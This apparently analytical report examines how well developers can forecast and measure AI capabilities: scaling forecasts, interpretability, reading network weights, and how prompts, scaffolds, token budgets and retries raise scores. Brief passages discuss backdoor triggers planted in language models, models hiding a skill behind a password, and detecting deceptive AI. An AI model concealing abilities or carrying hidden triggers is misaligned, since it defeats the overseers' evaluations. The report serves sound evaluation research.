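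Forecast accuracy also varies widely between subjects on the same exam. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a typical error of 1.2 percentage points for high school psychology and 7.6 for college chemistry on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of fields. Computer security was among the more predictable subjects, with an error of 1.6 points, but the exam only asks questions about security, so an accurate forecast of the score would not have warned anyone that a model could write working exploits.

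A better choice of measurement can reduce the errors. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used copies of a model saved early in training to forecast its accuracy after about 18 times as many training steps. They compared forecasts based on the loss, the amount of computing used, and a proxy measure derived from expert solutions to the task.

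| Task | Error with proxy | Error with loss | Error with computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 0.3 points | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| Social situations (SocialIQA) | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Harder science questions (ARC Challenge) | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
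| Easier science questions (ARC Easy) | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |

On average, forecasts based on the proxy were off by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for those based on loss and 4.8 for those based on compute, but no method was the most accurate on every task. On HellaSwag, all the curves fitted the early data well, including two that then missed by about ten points, so a developer could not have picked the right one by its fit. The researchers were also forecasting the later progress of a model already in training, which is easier than forecasting the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. They needed expert solutions for each task, so they could only make forecasts for tasks that someone had already thought of.

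In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to get around that last difficulty by describing tasks in general terms. They wrote 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more, for how much a question requires things such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on these scales. The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions and, for each model, trained a simple statistical program to predict from the ratings which questions the model would get right.

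They scored these predictions by AUROC, the probability that the program gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The average was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. Two rival methods did worse on the new material. The drop on new benchmarks was largest for models that reason at length before answering, as most frontier models now do.

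*Nature* published the work on April 1, 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*. Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the work, gives an accuracy of about 88 percent for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 in its summary, *ADeLe*. That is close to the two models' AUROC on familiar tasks in the 2025 paper, 0.88 and 0.87. AUROC measures ranking, not the share of predictions that come true, so it would be risky to assume that 88 percent of forecasts about unfamiliar tasks turn out right.

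The method needs results from a finished model, so by itself it cannot predict anything before training. A developer could try to extrapolate a model's position on each scale from smaller models and then compare it with the demands of a task, but errors in both steps would carry into the forecast. Forecasters also have almost no data on the hardest tasks, which are often the dangerous ones. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applied similar scales to 19,535 test questions and found none that reached level 5 on any scale.

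Before training, then, a developer could honestly give an official a predicted loss and predicted scores on named tests, with a record of how wrong such score predictions have been, but not a list of everything the model will be able to do.

### A steady average and an unsteady skill

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), discussing earlier research, notes that averages over many tasks are easier to forecast than most single tasks. One reason is that if a hundred skills each improve suddenly but at different times, their average rises gradually. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen fairly steadily since 2024. Someone who had extended that line could have roughly predicted how capable the leading models of 2026 would be overall, but not how good they would be at hacking.

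UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks hacking separately, using a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of work by a human expert, at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. Each model may use up to 2.5 million tokens per task, a limit that keeps results comparable over the years but understates what recent models can do. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends.

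UK AISI checked its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This showed that no single past model was responsible for the trend, but not that new models would follow it. UK AISI had said that its curve was not a prediction, and a developer that used it as one would have underestimated both models.

Nobody can say how far the two models exceeded the trend, because the test doesn't have enough hard tasks to measure them. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which takes twelve, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. UK AISI does not know whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. It also looked at METR's time horizons for general software work, a broader skill than hacking. The doubling time there was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with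 it, although adding one model rarely changes a fitted curve much.

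## Can a developer read a model's abilities from its internal workings?

A developer that cannot forecast a model's abilities might still hope to find them in the finished weights. Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that the weights and the architecture (the plan of how the model combines them) fully specify what a network will do with every possible input. The hard part is turning that specification into a description that a person could use.

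### Why weights are not a blueprint

An engineer can calculate from a drawing how a part will perform before anyone makes it. For example, a rod with a cross-section of 100 square millimetres, made of steel that yields at 250 newtons per square millimetre, will hold about 25,000 newtons before it stretches permanently. The engineer can calculate this because they know which part carries the load and which of its properties matter.

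A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number, its activation. If each unit had one job, such as noticing chess, an inspector could go through the units and write down the jobs. In practice, one unit takes part in many functions and one function involves many units. Suppose, to take an invented example, that a network has only two units but must keep track of three topics. It can represent each topic as a pair of activations:

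| Topic | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 0 |
| Law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Chemistry | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a topic, a later layer multiplies the current activations by that topic's pair and adds the two products. For a text about law, the check for law gives 1 and the other checks give −0.5, so the network can tell the topics apart by ignoring negative results. An inspector who looks only at unit 1 sees a number that changes with all three topics. The method fails if a text covers all three topics at once, because the activations then add up to zero, the same as for a text about none of them. But most topics are absent from most texts, so a network can still represent more topics than it has units, which researchers call superposition.

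The position of a weight in the file means little. Researchers at Northeastern University (2026) note that reordering the units in a layer, with a matching change in the next layer, rearranges the weights but leaves what the network does exactly the same. A layer of 100 units can be ordered in about 10^158 ways.

### Finding features

A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to something recognisable, like each pair in the table. To find features in a real model, researchers run a great deal of text through it and record the activations. They then train a second program to rebuild each recording from a long list of patterns, using only a few at a time:

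x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the recorded set of activations, each d is a pattern, and each f is the strength of that pattern in the recording. The strength is usually zero. The researchers guess what a pattern stands for by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. They can check the guess by strengthening the pattern and watching what the model does.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, compiled a list of up to 34 million patterns in the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One pattern responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it enough, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This is good evidence about that one pattern, but the list had large gaps. The model could name every London borough, yet the researchers found patterns for only about 60 percent of them. An inspector relying on the list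 might have wrongly concluded that the model had no information about the rest.

A longer list of features would only partly solve this. A feature shows that a model can distinguish something, but not what the model can do with that distinction. A model with a feature for memory errors in code might be able to write exploits, or it might only recognise the subject. Researchers also find features only for things that occur in the text they run through the model. A sample of ordinary web pages may never activate an ability that comes into play several hours into an attack on a browser.

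### Tracing one answer

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to show how features combine to produce an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model in which features replaced some of the units, ran one prompt through it, and calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They then removed the weak links, which left a diagram small enough for a person to study.

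In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed features for Texas combining with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". An ordinary test could not have shown that the model first identified the state and then its capital, because a model might also produce "Austin" from a memorized sentence about Dallas. Knowing that the model uses these two steps gives some reason to expect correct answers about other states.

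But the diagram describes only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the copy captured only part of the computation. Anthropic said that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuit for a prompt of tens of words. UK AISI's hacking tests allow 2.5 million tokens per task. At three hours for every 50 tokens, tracing one full-length attempt would take one person 150,000 hours, or about 75 years of work. Automation could greatly reduce this time, but someone would still have to get the model to attempt the hack before tracing it.

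Reading what a model writes while it works is much quicker than examining its internal workings, but this written reasoning is an incomplete guide to the model's computation. Models can also do a good deal without it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored at least 98 percent on 10 of 37 benchmarks that allow no written reasoning.

### Comparing two versions

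A developer has often already tested an earlier version of a model. It can subtract the old weights from the new ones, or compare the two versions' features, and try to interpret only what changed. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) mentions one such method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, in which researchers train an add-on that describes in words how further training changed a model.

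Examining a model's internal workings can reveal things that prompting misses. The trading firm Jane Street planted hidden triggers in three language models and challenged the public to find them. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports no progress with an approach based on prompts and activations, then success on some of the models with other methods that use their internals. The results are partial, though, and entrants knew that each model had a trigger, whereas a developer examining its own model doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

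A comparison also leaves out whatever the old version could already do, and the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), Astra edited 0.016 percent of the weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. Qwen's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Maier (2026) explains in *Weight-Space Programming* that the edit added no mathematical ability. Qwen had been getting stuck repeating itself, and the share of its answers that reached the length limit fell from 93 to 33 percent. An inspector comparing the two versions would have seen a small change in two layers, and would probably have had to run the model to discover how much its score had risen.

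### Can one model read another's weights?

The same post, which Takehi and colleagues published on November 2, 2026, also made the bolder claim that Astra can infer what a network does from its weights alone. In one experiment, Astra received the 17,253 weights of a network that plays a simple video game. It had no tools and could not run the network, but it correctly identified the game as Breakout, with 99 percent confidence. It also correctly identified the games that three other networks play and the shapes that three small image generators produce. If this worked on large models, a developer could perhaps ask one model for a list of another's abilities.

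The game networks were unusually easy to read. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that the prompt labelled the inputs with names such as "agent" and "moving objects". His code shows a 10-by-10 grid with five labelled channels, giving 500 inputs that each connect to 32 units. These 16,000 connections hold about 93 percent of the network's weights, so most of the network is attached directly to a labelled input. He drew a heat map of these weights' sizes with three lines of code. In Breakout, the agent's weights lie along the bottom row, where the paddle moves. Goedecke thinks people could recognise at least three of the four games from such maps. Doing the arithmetic without a calculator is still impressive, but the middle layers of a language model have no labels of this kind.

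The repair of Qwen is not evidence that raw weights can be read either. Honnibal objects in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (2026) that the summary conflates experiments with quite different methods, since Astra repaired Qwen by writing Python programs. It could also run Qwen on practice problems. Wang, Hsu and colleagues argue in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (2026) that the edit amounts to activation steering, a known technique that pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction. The improvement itself seems real. Maier reports that an engineer at Hugging Face rebuilt the edited model from the published logs and reran the evaluation.

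Astra's results on language models were mixed. Using Python, it identified exactly which parts of three small models copy earlier text, after the researchers had removed the models' input and output layers. Maier considers this the strongest part of that experiment because the researchers could check the answers against measurements, though Astra used an already published method. Astra also had to pick which of two language models was sycophantic, or too eager to agree with users. It failed all four times when it had only the weights. Once it could choose texts and see which earlier words the models attended to, it picked correctly for all three pairs, but guessing would achieve that one time in eight.

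Ahmed tested how much such readings depend on familiar examples. He trained small image classifiers, each with about 125,000 weights, and gave the weights as text to Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, which had no tools. CIFAR-10, the best known of his datasets, contains small pictures of vehicles and animals in ten classes. He worded the question differently in the satellite test, so its confidence figure is not strictly comparable with the others.

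| Network | Claude's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, with the outputs in a new order | CIFAR-10, but every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, with the weights scrambled | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Japanese characters | MNIST, a famous set of handwritten digits | 80% |
| Satellite images | Animal photographs | 70% |

The satellite network was 99.57 percent accurate, yet Claude interpreted the network's output for trees as "frog". Claude did correctly work out that one network had stopped training after about three updates, and it found the split between vehicles and animals even after Ahmed moved the outputs. But it then named the classes from memory of their usual order. Ahmed ran most tests only once and did not test Astra, so he does not claim to refute the original post. Still, his results suggest that a correct answer about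 a famous dataset is weak evidence that a model understood the weights.

The most relevant result for a safety certificate comes from *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), which gave several models tools for analysing a network's weights but strictly limited how often they could run the network. On ten reading tasks, scored from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.93 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74. Five other tasks tested whether a model could distinguish a blocked skill, as when the loops blocked Qwen's mathematics, from one the network had never learned. A developer that wants to certify that its model cannot write exploits has to make the same distinction. On these five tasks, three Claude models scored about 0.5, roughly what guessing would give, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26. There were few tasks, with one or two runs each, and Marasini and colleagues gave zero to any run that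 their software flagged for possible cheating, so the true scores may be higher.

All of these networks were tiny compared with a frontier model. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who did not take part in the work, told the Hindustan Times that Astra had probably learned to do this from people's earlier experiments. According to the newspaper, a full understanding of frontier models is still a long way off.

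### Could a certificate rest on interpretability?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is among the optimists. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he compared the goal of interpretability research to a brain scan for AI and said that Anthropic wanted methods that could reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Understanding how a model works could let developers predict its behavior in many situations from a few tests, as engineers do with brakes. It could also reveal an ability that the model does not show in tests.

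Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability methods are unlikely to become reliable enough to depend on alone. He was writing about deception, but incomplete lists of features cause the same problem when developers look for abilities. Nanda does not think behavioural tests are reliable enough alone either, and recommends using both.

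For now, behavioural testing is a better choice for the main evidence of a model's abilities than an interpretation of its internal workings. Researchers check their interpretations by changing something inside a model and seeing how it behaves, and interpretability methods work best on behaviour people already know about. A missing explanation doesn't rule out approval, since regulators have approved drugs whose mechanism nobody knew.

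A blind trial could change this. An independent body could train frontier-sized models, some with a dangerous skill, some that hide the skill unless the prompt contains a password, and some that never learned it. Inspectors would examine the internals without testing for the skill or knowing in advance which skill to look for. If they sorted 60 models correctly, the trial would show with 95 percent confidence that their error rate on models of that kind was below about 5 percent. A certificate could then cite the inspection as evidence that a skill was absent. If the inspectors did no better than the models in WeightBench, while testers who could prompt and retrain the same models found the hidden skill, an authority would have good reason to keep using behavioural tests.

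## How much more can the same model do with better prompts, tools and computing time?

Evaluators learn what a model can do mostly by running it, and each run requires a choice of prompt, tools and token budget. Researchers have measured how much these choices affect the score when the model's weights stay the same, and have also measured the effect of fine-tuning, which changes the weights slightly. The effects range from no improvement to a score several times higher.

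### Prompts

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computing for each token it produces. When it has to answer an arithmetic problem immediately, it must do the whole calculation within that amount. Writing out the intermediate steps first lets it solve the problem in pieces, using each step to produce the next.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that adding one sentence to a prompt could greatly raise a model's scores on arithmetic problems. A version of GPT-3 got 17.7 percent right on MultiArith, a set of school arithmetic problems. When they added "Let's think step by step", and then asked for the final answer in a second prompt, it got 78.7 percent. On GSM8K, a harder set of word problems, the score rose from 10.4 to 40.7 percent. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the scores were higher still, at 93.0 percent on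 MultiArith and 48.7 percent on GSM8K.

The sentence did not always help. On a test of common sense, the score fell from 68.8 to 64.6 percent. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it rose from 12.7 to 54.8 percent, but Kojima and colleagues got 54.3 percent without any reasoning, just by rewording the request for the answer. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so the model probably scored only 12.7 percent because it often answered in a form the scoring program could not read.

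A tester who asked this model plain questions in early 2022 would have reported that it was bad at school arithmetic, but any user who happened to add the right five-word sentence could have shown otherwise. Developers have since trained their models to reason before answering, so adding that sentence probably helps little today.

### Tools and scaffolds

Tools let a model check its work. For example, a model that can run its code doesn't have to guess whether the code works. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, also determines how much of its earlier work the model has access to, because a model retains nothing from one request to the next except what the scaffold gives back to it.

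This second function can make a large difference. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the organisation ARC Prize, is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline results for Astra on the same private games, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, each from a different scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a shorter version.

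ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
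| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. Runs with the adapter also cost less at every effort level, so the gain did not come from spending more on computing. In the cases Astra solved both with and without the adapter, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter.

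OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) offers a likely explanation. OpenAI had been puzzled by the low scores of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later showed a gain too.

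ARC Prize defends the plainer harness because it gives every company's models the same interface, which is sensible for comparing them. The adapter result is more relevant to an official who wants to know what customers could get out of Astra, since OpenAI offers both features to developers who build on its models. Comparing results from different harnesses is clearly a mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness, and the outlet admits that it did so too. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that same harness.

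A more elaborate scaffold does not always help. One of the simplest designs, called ReAct, lets the model take an action, shows it the result, and repeats. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default scaffolds, which include ReAct, with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their own models. Neither product gave a longer time horizon with the models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. But Gundlach, Brown and colleagues examined a public leaderboard of agents and concluded that in some cases the choice of scaffold matters nearly as much as the choice of model. These findings can both be right. A scaffold that makes a model forget its own plans hurts performance a lot, but refining one that already works may add little.

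### Longer runs

If a model runs out of tokens, the run counts as a failure, even if the model was close to a solution. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this matters, using results for 12 models on seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, the researchers, most of them at UK AISI, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five of the benchmarks. They took the results for the other two, which test hacking, from the institute's earlier work, which covered ten models on one and five on the other under nearly the same rules.

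They set token budgets at what they describe as 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults, and ran each task five times under each set of conditions. The scaffold was a simple ReAct loop with compaction. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, unless a second model judged that it had given equivalent answers three times in a row. In half of the main experiment's runs, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was right, and in the other half it was told only that the answer had been saved.

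| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench (tasks at a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
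| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large averages are imprecise because their reported spread is almost as big as the gains themselves. The FrontierMath sample also had only twelve problems, so a single problem can shift a model's score by eight percentage points. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because evaluators already use generous budgets there. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a companion article, reports that increasing the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25 percent.

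Hacking tasks needed the largest token budgets. One of the two cyber benchmarks has 71 exercises in which a model proves it has broken in by retrieving a hidden piece of text. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8 percent of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

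The other cyber benchmark is The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Folkerts and colleagues, at UK AISI and Irregular, had earlier measured how far agents get in such attacks. According to UK AISI, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues report that three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently because it could get no further and Mythos Preview because it was already completing most of the steps. An evaluator can tell these two cases apart only by looking at how many steps the model was completing when it levelled off.

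Models use more tokens on tasks that take people longer. On the software and hacking tasks that UK AISI examined, an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work, though individual tasks vary a lot. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety.

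The best current models have an 80 percent time horizon of roughly 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, the budget UK AISI used for its earlier hacking trend. With 50 million tokens, the horizon rises to 14 hours. No task in the earlier test was that long, so unless UK AISI has added longer ones, the 14-hour figure comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the lengths of the tasks tested. It is best read as showing only that the horizon is much longer than 2 hours.

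Progress also looks faster at the larger budget. For models released over the past year, UK AISI found that the trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In February, the institute estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months. A trend 60 percent steeper than that would have a doubling time of about 3 months (4.7 ÷ 1.6). UK AISI does not give this figure, and its February estimate covered a longer period. But anyone who planned by the slower trend would underestimate newer models by more each year.

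In UK AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain took more tokens than the last. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or a little over 5 points per doubling. At that rate, another 5 points would require a total of 100 million tokens, and 5 more would require 200 million.

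A single run is still cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At that average, five runs at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, a trivial amount compared with the cost of developing one. But costs rise quickly for longer tasks. UK AISI mentions an Epoch AI test of rebuilding existing programs from scratch, in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens on a task.

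### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If a model solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2 percent chance of completing a task on each try, it has about an 87 percent chance of completing it at least once in 100 tries. But an evaluator who makes only five tries, as UK AISI did under each set of conditions, has a 90 percent chance of seeing no success. The evaluator could honestly report five failures on a task that an attacker with a few hundred dollars would probably complete.

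*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed that a weak model can solve far more problems when it gets many tries at each. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent of the software problems in one benchmark on a single try and 56 percent with 250 tries. The best system at the time fixed 43 percent on a single try. Gemma-2B, a tiny model, solved 0.02 percent of programming contest problems on a single try and 7.1 percent with 10,000 tries. Pythia, another family of small models, solved none of the contest problems even with 10,000 tries, which is the result the formula gives when p is zero.

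An evaluator cannot safely put an average success rate into the formula. Suppose a benchmark has one task that a model solves 20 percent of the time and another that it solves 0.1 percent of the time. The average is about 10 percent, for which the formula predicts 65 percent after ten tries. But the model will solve the easier task within ten tries 89 percent of the time and the harder one 1 percent of the time, an average of 45 percent. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) covers the general case. The chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially on any single problem, but the average chance over many problems shrinks more slowly, because the problems still unsolved after many tries are mostly the hard ones.

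Repeated attempts are useful only if somebody can recognise the successful one. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. At least one answer was right for 82.9 percent of the problems with 100 tries, and for 98.4 percent with 10,000. But when they used standard methods to choose one answer for each problem, such as taking the most common, the share of problems answered correctly rose at best from 40.5 to 41.4 percent over the same range.

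Repeated attempts are more dangerous in fields where it is easy to check the results. A hacker can tell at once whether an exploit has worked, but someone with a hundred different recipes for a poison may have no safe way to find out which is correct, so a hundred tries may be little more useful than one.

The UK AISI data support this. On Humanity's Last Exam, models that were told whether each answer was right improved by 25.2 points between their first submission and their best, compared with 9.3 points without that information. Even the 9.3-point gain reflects lenient scoring, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

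McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs on the same total budget. Using ten runs raised the success rate from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63 to 65 percent on FrontierMath, where each attempt needs many tokens to make progress. Someone testing a model's ability to do long, complicated tasks would therefore do better to start with long runs and add repeats once each run has enough tokens.

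### Fine-tuning and a common measure

Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small set of examples for a particular purpose. It can teach a model to use a tool or to give kinds of answers it rarely gave before. It requires either the model's weights or a service through which the developer lets customers adapt the model.

Fine-tuning and better prompts are hard to compare because researchers test them on different tasks. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They take a model trained with compute C, add an enhancement, and record its score. Then they estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. The gain is C′/C.

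Davidson and colleagues give the example of Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that researchers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. They estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much computing to train, so on these tests the tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training computing would have.

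| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | more than 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold (LATS) | more than 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | more than 20 on some tests | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Choosing the best-rated of 100 answers | more than 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
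| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | unchanged |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a short account of the same research, is the source of the usual summary that such enhancements equal 5 to 20 times more training compute for less than 1 percent of the cost. It also gives a typical range of 5 to 30 times. These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. They also point out that extra training tends to improve a model at many things, while an enhancement may improve it at only one. Fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions improved its instruction-following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but it didn't help with many other language tasks.

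The estimates also describe models from 2023 and earlier, and several of these enhancements have since become a normal part of training, so it would be wrong to multiply a current model's abilities by 20. The low cost of the enhancements is probably the more durable finding, and it means that many people who could never train a frontier model could afford to improve one. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4. One percent of that is $500,000, and some of the fine-tuning they reviewed cost less than 0.01 percent of the original training, which would be under $5,000.

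### Has the gap shrunk?

Some researchers think that the gap between what models do by default and what they could do with more effort has stayed level or shrunk since GPT-4's release in 2023. Developers now train models by trial and error on many tasks, which already brings out much of what once required a clever prompt. METR's finding that specialised coding products did no better than its own scaffolds fits this view. The same researchers accept that the gap may still be wide in messy work where success is hard to check, because it is harder to train models on such work.

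UK AISI's results support them on some points and contradict them on others. Newer models gained less than older ones from splitting a budget into separate attempts, on all five benchmarks in the main experiment. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one. But newer models generally made better use of long runs. On the hacking tasks, they reached harder problems and solved them more reliably, and one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the budget rose from 2.5 to 50 million tokens. Until late 2025, extra budget rarely changed the results of such tests, because models got stuck early. Much of the gap between what models do in tests and what they can do now seems to depend on the budget rather than the prompt.

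Longer runs do not help on some tasks. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. They may have lacked medical knowledge that more thinking could not supply. The scoring may also be at fault, since GPT-4o mini, a much older and smaller model, graded the answers. Models also sometimes reached a good answer and then made it worse. But the plateau applied only to long runs. When McFadyen and colleagues split the token budget into ten attempts and counted the best, the share of conversations with an above-median answer rose from 50 to 78 percent.

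UK AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the benchmark. The institute has yet to publish the details, so it is unclear how many of these declines are noise from small numbers of runs. If most are real, a developer would have to test each new version again on tasks that an earlier version had passed.

### What a single score means

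Most published scores come from set-ups well short of the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined more than 18,000 papers that test language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. It used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to compare the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of that paper's tests. In the median paper, the best model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the lag was growing by about 4 points a year.

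The true lag may be smaller. Most papers don't report when the testing took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the date. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median lag was only 3.52 points. The papers are also vague about set-ups. Among full papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21 percent report whether it was switched on. Yet about half of all abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general.

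Small handicaps in a test can combine into a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine separate choices, such as using an older model, no tools or a basic prompt, each reduce measured performance by a tenth, 39 percent remains (0.9^9). They acknowledge that real handicaps are not independent and that one improvement can partly make up for the lack of another. The calculation still gives readers reason to be wary of a paper that reports failure without describing the set-up.

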